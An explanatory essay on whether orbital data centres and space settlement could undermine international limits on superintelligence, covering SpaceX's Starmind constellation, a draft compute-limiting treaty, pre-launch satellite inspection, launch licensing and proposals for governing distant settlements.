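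Since 2022, the United States has required licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded partly by renting such chips in other countries, which did not require putting computers in orbit. In November 2026 the US government extended the licence requirement to some of the data centres that serve these companies. The controls limit what a rival can buy but do not restrain American developers.

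Leading AI companies have also published policies on the safeguards they would apply to more dangerous models, but each company can change its own policy. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, though no such agreement exists yet.

### Why proposals count chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the computation used to train AI systems, and they have drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Ideally a treaty would limit what an AI system could do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

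Computation is easier to police than ideas because it needs hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can supply them. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes a machine needed to produce them. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, so its power lines and waste heat are visible from space.

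The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also confine every group of chips with more capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to declared facilities under continuous monitoring. The chip limit makes the training limit hard to break in secret. Sixteen H100s can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. With 10,000 H100s, reaching 10²⁴ would take little more than a day.

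Chip limits would become less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Their draft treaty therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, a restriction that is much harder to verify. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

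### Would the draft treaty reach orbit?

The draft has no clause on chips in space, but Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". A state of registry keeps jurisdiction over its satellites, so a party would have to apply the limits to the satellites it registers.

The detailed rules are written for chips in buildings. Under one suggested standard, inspectors could reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. If they suspected cheating, the nation "in which the site is present" would have to admit them within 24 hours, but a satellite is not present in any nation. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. They could not certify this for a chip that failed in orbit, although it would probably burn up when the satellite re-entered the atmosphere.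 The article on the use of force describes superintelligence developed "anywhere on earth" as a threat to all parties. That wording omits orbit, an oversight that a few words could fix.

Even a single satellite could carry enough computing power to fall under the draft treaty's limits. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* reports that the first satellite in SpaceX's planned constellation will carry a version of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system with 72 AI chips. The draft treaty lists an earlier 72-chip system as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, the satellite could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about 160 days, and its chips are several times faster than that.

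Read strictly, the draft would probably ban such satellites, because it requires owners to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. So orbit would not be a loophole for a party that took the text seriously. The greater problem would come during negotiations, when computing in orbit could keep countries from agreeing on limits even if nobody used it to evade them. A country that already had thousands of AI satellites might refuse to sign a treaty that outlawed them, or might demand an exception.

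### Who plans to compute in orbit

Most plans for orbital data centres use an orbit that follows the line between day and night, where solar panels are in almost constant sunlight. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. Its satellites would carry the company's own AI chips and fly in clusters, with about a kilometre or less between satellites. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 operational satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. The American start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. It has since applied to operate 88,000 orbital data centres, according to the American Astronomical Society.

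SpaceX, which has bought Musk's AI company xAI, has the largest plan. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio frequencies that American satellites use, and its *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) records that SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX defended the plan as a way to meet surging demand for AI computing with solar power.

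The FCC approved SpaceX's application on 25 November. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives deadlines of November 2033 for the first satellite, 2038 for half of them and 2040 for all of them. The satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind, would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists spectrum restrictions and safeguards against radio interference among the conditions. These are the FCC's usual concerns, and they do not limit the capability of the AI the satellites may run.

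SpaceX's own timetable is much faster than the FCC's. In August, Musk promised 10 gigawatts of computing in orbit by the end of 2027, with launches starting early that year (Васин (2026), in *SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»*), though Open Magazine puts the first launch in late 2027. On 1 December, NVIDIA unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform it designed for the satellites (Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*). SpaceX has been more cautious with investors, warning them that its orbital computing was unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Satellite Today (2026).

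### What it would cost

The main attraction of computing in orbit is energy. A solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth, and it needs no batteries for the night. The main obstacle is the cost of launch, which Forethought puts at about $1,500 per kilogram today. It estimates that orbital data centres would match the cost of those on Earth if launch cost around $100 per kilogram. Its model includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt in every version, so any differences in total cost come from other expenses.

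| Location and assumptions | Cost per gigawatt over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, own solar panels with batteries only | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

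At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, computing in orbit is only about 5 per cent cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth, a smaller difference than the uncertainty in several of the inputs. The saving rises to about 18 per cent at $50. The launch price depends mainly on how often SpaceX can reuse Starship, its largest rocket. Forethought calculates about $93 per kilogram if each booster and upper stage flies ten times, and $51 if each flies 25 times.

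Cooling is less of an obstacle than critics often suggest. In a vacuum, a data centre can lose heat only by radiating it, but the amount a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. After subtracting the sunlight and earthlight it absorbs, a panel sheds about 633 watts per square metre at 20°C and 866 at 40°C. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of chips would need roughly 160 square metres of radiator at the lower temperature and 115 at the higher. Forethought expects radiators to account for 2 to 5 per cent of total cost, though nobody has yet flown the lightweight kind it assumes at the necessary scale.

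Failed chips may cost more, because technicians can replace them on Earth but not in orbit, where the panels and radiators built to serve them go to waste. If 9 per cent of chips fail each year, about 62 per cent (0.91⁵) still work after five years. To allow for this, the model adds 38 per cent to spending on launch and on hardware other than chips. Radiation could raise the failure rate, although Google found no permanent faults when it tested its chips at 20 times the dose expected over five years.

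Commercial laser links between satellites are far too slow for training a large model across them. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results after every step, and these links carry only 1 to 100 gigabits a second. Google hopes to reach 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits a second by flying satellites close together. Running a finished model, known as inference, is much easier to spread across satellites because each user's request is independent, so Forethought expects orbital data centres to do mainly inference at first.

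The distance between satellites in a loose constellation would slow communication between their chips, which is mildly reassuring for a treaty that restricts training. Scher and colleagues suggest imposing a similar limit on Earth by slowing the connections between chips so that their owners can use them only for inference. But distance would not slow communication among the 72 chips inside one satellite. Some training also needs less communication because it now consists largely of having a model attempt tasks and scoring the results. And a constellation that could only run models would still be dangerous if those models were dangerous to run.

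In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX puts about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit in 2031, by which time data centres on Earth may have grown by 100 gigawatts. In its fast scenario, orbit holds up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The first step of the fast scenario, Starship deploying a new generation of internet satellites in 2026, has happened. *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Starship reached orbit and released 26 of them in September, and that SpaceX caught the upper stage after an orbital flight in November. SpaceX has not yet shown that it can fly the same upper stage repeatedly, which is what lowers launch prices. Assuming that AI does not transform the economy first, Forethought expects orbit to hold little of the world's computing before 2030 but thinks it could receive much of what companies build in the decade after.

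### How far a company could escape

Companies are already going to orbit partly to avoid rules about land and electricity. Local opposition had blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of American data centre projects by mid-2025, and connecting to the grid can take five years. A satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies and can then launch the same design repeatedly. This mild case of the escape route would hardly worry Deudney, since planning laws do not limit AI.

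Escaping laws on AI itself would be harder. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies in space, and the state that registers a satellite has jurisdiction over it. Some laws would also still apply to servers in orbit. The AI Act covers any company that sells a model in the European Union, wherever its chips are, and EU data protection law covers companies based in the EU even if they process the data elsewhere.

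A company could exploit gaps in these rules by choosing a lenient state of registry, as shipowners register vessels in countries with light regulation. Suppose a start-up from a country without AI laws buys a launch in Texas and its home government registers the satellite. The United States would still count as a launching state and could refuse the launch, since the Federal Aviation Administration reviews payloads. The tardigrades on Beresheet avoided that review because nobody declared them, but a rocket full of AI satellites would be hard to overlook. The gap would be wider if the start-up could use a rocket from a country that did not scrutinize payloads.

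A sale in orbit would be harder to police. Under the Registration Convention, only a launching state can be the state of registry. If an American company sold a working satellite to a firm in a country that had no part in the launch, the United States would keep legal jurisdiction over the satellite while the buyer controlled it, the same split that would arise if the Mars base declared independence. Requiring a government license for such sales would close most of this gap.

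Some countries' data laws require certain records to stay on their territory, and it is unclear whether sending them to a satellite that passes over dozens of countries counts as exporting them. Investigators would also find it harder to seize evidence. Police with a warrant can carry servers out of a building, but for a satellite they would need to take over its control centre or compel the operator to hand over the data. This works against a company with staff and bank accounts on the ground, but much less well if the operators are in a country that will not cooperate.

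Forethought concludes that orbital data centres would be harder to steal from than those on Earth but easier to destroy. No technician could walk out with a model, but anyone with an anti-satellite weapon could attack the satellite. A government trying to stop a dangerous training run might therefore have few options between persuading the operator and destroying the satellite. It could interfere with the satellite's radio links, but chips that had already received their instructions could keep working without contact.

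### How many chips fit in a rocket

The Federal Aviation Administration's site approvals currently allow up to 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought equates with about half a gigawatt of computing. That is about 3.4 megawatts per launch. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so one launch could carry at most the equivalent of 4,900 H100s. The real number might be half that, because servers also use power for memory, networking and other parts. Forethought's slow scenario has 1,095 launches for 4 gigawatts, which is a similar 3.7 megawatts per launch.

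| Computing in orbit | H100s, at most | Starship launches |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 megawatts | 4,900 | 1 |
| 70 megawatts | 100,000 | 20 |
| 500 megawatts | 710,000 | 145 |
| 10 gigawatts, Musk's goal for 2027 | 14 million | 2,900 |
| 100 gigawatts | 143 million | 29,000 |

At the present limit, launching Musk's 10 gigawatts would take 20 years, about four times the working life of a satellite. Even a 100-gigawatt network would need about 5,800 launches a year just to replace satellites that last five years.

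One advantage of computing in orbit for inspectors is that nobody can hide a Starship launch, and no other rocket is close to matching Starship's price and capacity. Forethought thinks competitors are three to five years behind on key milestones. A government could therefore estimate a rival's total computing in orbit by counting launches. On Earth, Scher and colleagues think that finding a cluster of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, and they estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Someone who wanted to train a forbidden model in secret would find it easier on Earth than in orbit.

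But counting launches is a crude check. One full Starship could carry about 300 times as many chips as the draft treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster. If the chips were connected well enough to work together, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two or three days. One falsely declared cargo would be enough to break the treaty, so inspectors would have to know what each rocket carried.

Relying on one rocket also concentrates power. SpaceX would control most of the world's access to orbital computing while competing with other AI companies to use it. The US government could restrain SpaceX through launch licences and contracts, but it might be reluctant if it came to depend on the company. Announcing the approval, FCC chairman Brendan Carr welcomed a "new frontier for the computing infrastructure" that American growth requires, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX wins FCC approval for data centre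 constellation in space*.

### Checking satellites before launch

The best time to inspect an AI satellite is before launch. Inspectors could count its chips and record their serial numbers, then watch workers seal it inside the rocket. The draft treaty contains much of what they would need. Parties would give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, inspectors could observe the transfer, and monitoring would start at the factory. Chips for orbit come from the same few factories as chips for Earth, so any that went missing on the way to the launch site would appear as a shortfall in the records.

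Inspecting Starmind satellites should be easier than checking a military satellite for a nuclear warhead. They would be commercial and nearly identical, so inspectors who had studied one in detail could check the next thousand quickly. SpaceX would want to protect its designs, but factory inspectors routinely face the same problem. Spy satellites that carried powerful AI chips would still be hard to inspect, because their owners do not want rivals near them.

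Inspectors cannot tell from a count of chips what the chips will be used for. Forethought suggests launching satellites without a model and uploading it later over an encrypted link, to protect it from thieves on the ground. That would also keep the model from inspectors. Inspectors would need equipment on the satellites that could report whether the chips were training or running a model, and perhaps switch them off. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state.

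Monitoring devices are usually vulnerable because the chip's owner can open the case and alter them, but the owner cannot reach them after launch. An attack would have to come by radio, through a software update or a stolen key. Outside observers could also roughly estimate a satellite's maximum power from the size of its solar panels. Forethought's figures for a new Starlink satellite imply about 200 watts per square metre, so 1,000 square metres of panel could supply no more than about 280 H100s.

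Inspection before launch requires the launching country's cooperation. It would work between members of a treaty who wanted to reassure each other, but it would reveal little about a country outside the treaty that launched its own rockets.

### Military uses and distant missions

The threat route depends on armed forces coming to rely on computing in orbit, and missile defence is one reason they might. An interceptor aimed at a rising missile has only a few minutes, so processing images aboard satellites instead of sending them to the ground would save time. A government that relied on such a system would probably oppose any limit that might slow the system down, especially if it thought a rival was cheating. The draft treaty already allows lighter physical inspection of facilities that are sensitive for national security, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.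 A constellation that served both military and civilian customers would be an obvious candidate for this kind of exemption.

Rivals would also have more reason to attack satellites if these ran a country's most important AI systems. Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, and an Iranian campaign in 2026 at times cut off more than 80 per cent of Starlink's data traffic. Weapons that could disable whole orbits would become more valuable, including the nuclear weapon that Russia denies building. AI in orbit might therefore undermine the Outer Space Treaty more than it undermines limits on AI. Enforcing the draft AI treaty could also weaken limits on space weapons, because it permits military action against forbidden chips as a last resort. In orbit, this could mean testing and using anti-satellite weapons that other governments are trying to restrict.

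So far this is only a possible chain of events. No state is known to have abandoned a limit on AI because of a rival's satellites, and few such limits exist.

The case for the need route is weaker. Spacecraft far from Earth must make some decisions themselves because radio commands arrive late. NASA's Perseverance rover chooses its own path around rocks, but its processor is far less powerful than a phone's, and the draft treaty allows AI for narrow uses such as driving. A crew on Mars might want a general model to help with medicine or repairs, but engineers could train it on Earth and send a copy. Only the training would come under the treaty's main limit. A self-repairing factory would need more capable AI than a rover does, though it would not obviously need superintelligence.

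### AI in distant settlements

Deudney worries that, in the long run, a settlement might build unsafe AI where Earth's governments could not stop it. Globus replies that distance also protects Earth, which is a reasonable argument for microbes or machines but a weak one for software. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent test data to Earth by laser at 25 megabits a second from 226 million kilometres away, close to Mars's average distance from Earth. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would arrive in less than four days. Someone on Earth would have to receive it and have enough chips to run it, so controls on Earth would still help.

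As with lunar factories, governments on Earth could limit a settlement's supply of chips while it had to import them. That is a stronger safeguard than distance, but it weakens as training becomes more efficient.

In his summary of Deudney's book, Fenwick raises a different objection, that superintelligence may come before any space settlement. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts that AI research will be automated between 2028 and 2033, and an independent city on Mars is much further off. If a company builds superintelligence first, restraint will have failed on Earth before a settlement could undermine it. Deudney's worry therefore matters only if governments hold superintelligence back for decades, which is how long Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last. Over that time, a settlement would find the limits easier to evade. If the computation needed for a given capability kept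 falling threefold each year, then after ten years a single H100 could take less than five hours to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, a run the treaty would forbid. The treaty would ban research to prevent such gains, but inspectors would find that ban the hardest part to check on Mars.

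## Rules designed to hold in new territory

Deudney recommends that governments not let anyone settle Mars, which would avoid the difficulty of inspecting it. Other writers expect people to settle there and look for rules that would still hold when they do.

### Staying on Earth for a few centuries

Deudney's programme, as Law & Liberty describes it, would have governments agree to give up long-range ballistic missiles, prohibit colonies on Mars and the asteroids, leave asteroid deflection to a joint international system, and extend the Outer Space Treaty to more kinds of military activity. He would keep satellites, robotic probes and shared space stations, and do more science with them. He told Crawford that he wants people to stay on Earth for "at least the next several centuries", not forever.

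A ban on settlement would block the escape and need routes far from Earth, because nobody would live on Mars to run a forbidden laboratory or ask for an exception. Giving up missiles and strengthening the Outer Space Treaty would address the threat route. The programme would do less to limit work close to Earth. For example, a company could still put AI chips in orbit.

Under their 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated whole classes of missiles, destroying 2,692 intermediate-range missiles in about three years while inspectors watched. Long-range missiles are harder to abolish because they closely resemble the rockets that launch satellites, and Deudney wants to keep those rockets. American Minotaur rockets reach orbit on motors from retired nuclear missiles, and engineers could convert a satellite launcher into a weapon. Inspectors would therefore have to watch launch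 companies long after the last missile was destroyed.

Cody Fenwick objects that keeping people on Earth might require a lot of coercion. Little is needed now, because only a few governments and companies can send anyone into space, and refusing a launch licence is enough to stop a company. But rockets and life support will probably become much cheaper over several centuries. Stopping every group in every country that could then afford to leave would require an authority with extensive powers. A ban on expansion might eventually need something similar to the oppressive world government that Deudney fears expansion would produce.

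Great powers would be the hardest to stop. The Law & Liberty reviewer thinks one of them might break the ban to gain a lasting economic or military advantage, or for the prestige of reaching Mars first, and concludes that reducing the risk may be the best anyone can do.

Crawford worries that if people wait, they might miss a limited opportunity to gain a foothold in the solar system, and so be stuck on Earth when they eventually need to leave. He also expects much of this expansion to happen anyway, because governments and companies are already pushing for it. On the night of the November 2026 elections, for example, President Trump called for "a permanent presence by American citizens" in space (Novelly, 2026, *Trump calls for space development on election night*). But expansion isn't inevitable. The first President Bush proposed sending people to Mars in 1989, and nobody has gone yet.

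An agreement to wait probably would not last for centuries either. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the delay is not longer because arms control deals decay. New START has expired, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The post therefore recommends that the parties get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two. The Antarctic Treaty has lasted much longer, but it forbids things that its parties had little wish to do. A ban on settling Mars might hold while settlement looked unprofitable, then come under strain once settlement looked profitable and the ban began to matter.

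*Space governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that governments are unlikely to agree on a serious delay, because there is money in the space industry and they fear that a rival would dominate space. It recommends instead deciding early how to settle property disputes and restrict weapons. A short delay with a definite purpose would be easier to defend than Deudney's. For instance, a government could refuse to license any permanent settlement until its founders accept resident inspectors.

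### A federation that includes the settlers

Crawford wants settlements to belong to a federal system from the day they are founded. Governments would start with fairly modest steps, such as strengthening the United Nations office and committee that deal with space. They might also give oversight of space to the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ that has been inactive since the last trust territory became independent in 1994, or create a world space agency, as the British rocket engineer Val Cleaver proposed in 1948. In the long run, Crawford hopes for a federal world government limited to problems that states cannot handle alone. Settlements would join as voting members and run their own local affairs.

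Including settlements in a world federation would address exemption most directly, because the settlers would be parties to the rules from the start. It would also weaken the threat route, since a settlement inside the federation would not be an armed outsider. However, no world federation exists. Even giving the Trusteeship Council a new job would probably require amending the UN Charter, which any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block. Crawford replies that building a federation and settling the solar system are both distant goals and may take about the same time. But SpaceX is already working on rockets for Mars, while no government is working on a world federation.

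Crawford's main evidence is the United States. In 1788 Alexander Hamilton warned that the states might fight over the unsettled land to their west. Instead, they ratified a constitution that guaranteed every state a republican government, and 37 new states later joined the original 13 under it. Crawford acknowledges the Civil War but argues that there would have been more wars without a union.

The American record is less reassuring about restraints than about peace. In 1787 Congress banned slavery in the territory north-west of the Ohio River before most of its settlers arrived. Slaveholders in what became Indiana and Illinois evaded the ban for decades with very long indentures, but the ban kept slavery from becoming established there. In 1820 Congress also banned slavery in part of the lands further west. It repealed that ban 34 years later to win the Southern votes needed to open Kansas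 and Nebraska to settlers and a railway. This looks like restraint reversal inside a working federation. Membership gives settlers a reason to respect common rules, but it also makes those rules subject to bargaining whenever new territory opens.

### Sending messages and sending inspectors

Crawford uses Deudney's own idea of "effective distance" to answer the common objection that the solar system is too big for a federation to govern. Effective distance measures how far apart two places are by how long communication between them takes. By that measure, the solar system is smaller than the United States was in 1787, because radio is so much faster than the mail was.

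This works for debates, elections and court hearings, but enforcement also requires people and equipment. In 1787 a letter and an official travelled at about the same speed, because somebody had to carry the letter, but radio messages now travel much faster than people or equipment can. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* makes a related point about ancient societies, where authority moved only as fast as a messenger.

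| Journey | Message | Officials or machines |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire to Georgia, 1787 | Weeks | Weeks |
| England to Australia by sailing ship | About three months | About three months |
| Earth to Mars | Up to about 20 minutes | Six months or more, after a wait of up to 26 months |
| Earth to Pluto | About five hours | Nine and a half years for NASA's New Horizons probe |
| Earth to the nearest star | 4.2 years | About 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light |

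A signal can reach Mars in 20 minutes, but a ship takes about six months. If a crisis began just after a launch date had passed, inspectors or troops might need almost three years to arrive. By comparison, when farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a federal whisky tax in 1794, President Washington had an army of about 13,000 men there within roughly three months. Kevin Kohler, cited in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, estimates that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months. Messages to Mars would arrive well within that limit, but ships would take at least twice as long.

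A federation could reduce the problem by stationing inspectors on Mars permanently. They would report by radio within minutes, so inspections would not have to wait for a ship. But they would depend on the settlers for air and could not be relieved quickly. Even on Earth, North Korea expelled its resident nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later.

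Governments could stop supply ships or shut down machines by radio without sending anyone to the settlement, at least while it still depended on Earth. But an embargo would punish everyone there for what one laboratory had done, and a government might hesitate to switch off a power plant that kept people breathing.

### The libertarian case

Some advocates of space settlement see the difficulty of governing settlers from Earth as a reason to leave them free. Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote that space offers "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Crawford discusses a more practical argument from Robert Zubrin, an engineer who campaigns for settling Mars. Zubrin thinks tyranny is unlikely there because nobody would volunteer to live under it, so settlements would have to compete for people by offering freedom.

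Crawford replies that most immigrants to the United States moved to a country that already had a government and a constitution, not to a wilderness. He also doubts that settlers would always have a choice, since a dictatorship on Earth could found a colony. Settlers would find it difficult to leave if the people in charge owned the only ship.

There is still a good case for letting settlers make their own rules. They would know local conditions better than a ministry on Earth, and it would be unfair to govern them for generations without giving them a vote. Different communities could also try different ways of living, and others could copy the ones that worked. These reasons support freedom only in matters that affect no one but the settlers, and many libertarians would accept a government that only prevented harm to others.

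Competition for settlers might not preserve restraints either. A settlement could attract people by permitting what others forbid, much as Próspera attracted customers for unapproved gene therapy.

### Rules that follow people and cargo

Governments can adapt methods that already work across borders instead of closing space or building a federation. They can start with laws that apply to people wherever they go.

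The partners in the International Space Station agreed in 1998 that each could prosecute its own nationals for crimes aboard. In 2022 Canada extended its criminal law to Canadian astronauts on the Moon. American laws against biological and chemical weapons already apply to Americans abroad. Trump's November proclamation claims a right to settle the solar system "under U.S. law", according to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026). If later administrations took that phrase seriously, American settlers could not escape the weapons laws by leaving Earth.

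Duties tied to nationality keep individuals from escaping limits by moving, but they weaken over generations. Under present American rules, a child born abroad to two citizens is a citizen only if one parent has lived in the United States. If Mars counts as abroad, many of the first settlers' grandchildren would not be Americans. The more immediate gap is companies, which even the Chemical Weapons Convention's nationality rule leaves out. American sanctions on Cuba and Iran close that gap by covering foreign companies that Americans own or control, and weapons treaties could likewise cover foreign companies that their members' nationals own or control.

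A launch licence covers everyone aboard, whatever their nationality. Since 1982 European governments have inspected foreign ships in their ports and detained unsafe ones regardless of flag. A country that hosts launches could follow this model and refuse any payload whose state of registry had not joined the main weapons treaties. The European Commission's proposed Space Act of 2025 takes a related approach and would apply safety and security rules to foreign satellite operators that sell services in the European Union.

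These conditions would be much stronger if one country controlled most launches. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. That possibility is the main objection to relying on American licences. China would struggle to distinguish a safety rule from an attempt to exclude it, and might respond by arming against American satellites. Conditions meant to prevent escape could then weaken restraint through the threat route. A shared list of conditions, which the United States also applied to its own military payloads, would be less alarming, but it would be harder to get the Pentagon to accept.

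Licence conditions also depend on someone checking the cargo. Inspectors have had free access to stations in Antarctica for decades, but inspections at missile factories are a closer model for checking what leaves. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar to that of the banned SS-20. The inspectors could X-ray large canisters leaving the plant. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah in return, and the arrangement lasted 13 years.

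The November 2026 proposal for governments to inspect one another's satellites before launch would extend this method to space. The AI Futures Project wants similar checks on AI chips, with American and Chinese auditors in each other's chip factories and data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A company would then have trouble secretly loading many chips onto a rocket. But inspection before departure covers only what people take with them, so it would become less useful as a settlement learned to make its own reactors, microbes or chips.

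### Treaties for places nobody has reached

Treaty drafters can prevent some exemptions by covering places and technologies before anyone uses them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty includes outer space, and the Biological Weapons Convention covers dangerous agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it did not need rewriting when scientists learned to edit genes. A treaty on superintelligence could apply in orbit and on other celestial bodies as well as on Earth. States would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this while nobody trains large models in space.

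A treaty can cover a whole territory and still leave out some of the weapons that threaten it. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing any weapon in outer space, and they revised it in 2014. It would ban Golden Dome's space-based interceptors, which are now legal. But it would not ban developing ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which both countries have tested, and it has no verification system. American officials rejected it for both reasons. A treaty that leaves out weapons its sponsors have tested is unlikely to calm the fears behind the threat route.

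Scheduling a review is safer than scheduling an expiry, because the five-year balloon ban lapsed just as airships became useful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a model for replacing an expiry with reviews. It had an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 the parties made it permanent, and they still meet about every five years to review it. *AI 2040* uses a more flexible version, in which the United States and China set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together as safety research advances. A government that wants a higher ceiling then has a reason to stay in the agreement and negotiate. The danger is that the parties raise the ceiling whenever it begins to restrict them.

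Some needs will be genuine, and a treaty that makes no allowance for them may lose members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a good procedure for this. In 1992 its parties agreed to permit an "essential use" only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no acceptable alternative. They let manufacturers use the banned gases in asthma inhalers until other propellants were ready, then ended the exception. The parties approved these uses jointly and in limited quantities, so no government could decide alone that its own need was essential.

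Deudney's joint system for deflecting asteroids would apply the same principle to nuclear explosives in space if its members agreed to use them only against a confirmed threat. The procedure would also suit reactor fuel. It would be less reliable in an emergency, when there might be no time for a vote, or if a powerful industry wanted an exception. For example, American farmers kept winning exemptions for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, for about a decade after the Montreal Protocol's 2005 deadline.

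### Dividing up the stars in advance

The AI Futures Project's supplement to *AI 2040* on space governance considers how to divide other stars and galaxies once superintelligence makes it possible to reach them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept this out of the main text because it feared that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a proposal to give people claims to distant resources, which they could sell, perhaps after a waiting period. The team also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth now, another tenth in a century, another in a millennium, and so on. The shares would be decided in advance because people who expected bargaining power to settle the division would spend the most dangerous years of AI development competing for position. Guaranteed shares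 might therefore weaken the threat route, because a government would have less reason to drop limits on AI for fear of losing distant resources to a rival.

The LessWrong post argues that sales would undermine such a division. Wealthy people could buy up galaxies and keep them permanently, much as a few Russians gained control of state companies in the 1990s after ordinary citizens sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply. People who foresaw this would try to get rich before the division, and might fight any safety measure that delayed it. The post proposes forbidding sales or leaving most of the resources unallocated. Either would reduce the rush to get rich, though a ban on sales would also stop people from trading a distant galaxy for something they wanted more.

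The scenario's settlers would govern themselves under a few universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture. One participant in a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, suggested adding a right to leave but thought a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define. Another asked what would stop believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever. Such people might never want to leave, so a right to leave would not help them. Even a short list of bans therefore needs a lot of interpretation, and someone to enforce it.

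### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026 Forethought took up an idea for enforcement that the supplement mentions only briefly. Every probe to another star would carry a superintelligent AI that enforced a small set of universal bans wherever the probe settled. The idea is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

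Ordinary law enforcement relies on punishing people after they break the rules, but this fails over interstellar distances. Suppose a settlement 50 light years away attacks its neighbours. The news takes 50 years to reach Earth, and a force travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 500 to get there, which gives the offender 550 years to prepare. Between galaxies the delay runs to millions of years, and Forethought adds that the inhabitants of any particular galaxy would have little reason to take on the burden of responding. Some offences would also leave nobody to punish. One speculative example is vacuum decay, a change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether it is physically possible to trigger this.

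Small risks matter more when there are many settlements. If each of ten billion star systems independently had a one in a billion chance of committing some terrible act, the chance that at least one would do so is about 99.995 per cent. Forethought applies this reasoning to systems that create suffering on a vast scale or waste resources in a race to expand. The reasoning does not apply in the same way to vacuum decay, because if vacuum decay is physically impossible, no number of attempts will cause it.

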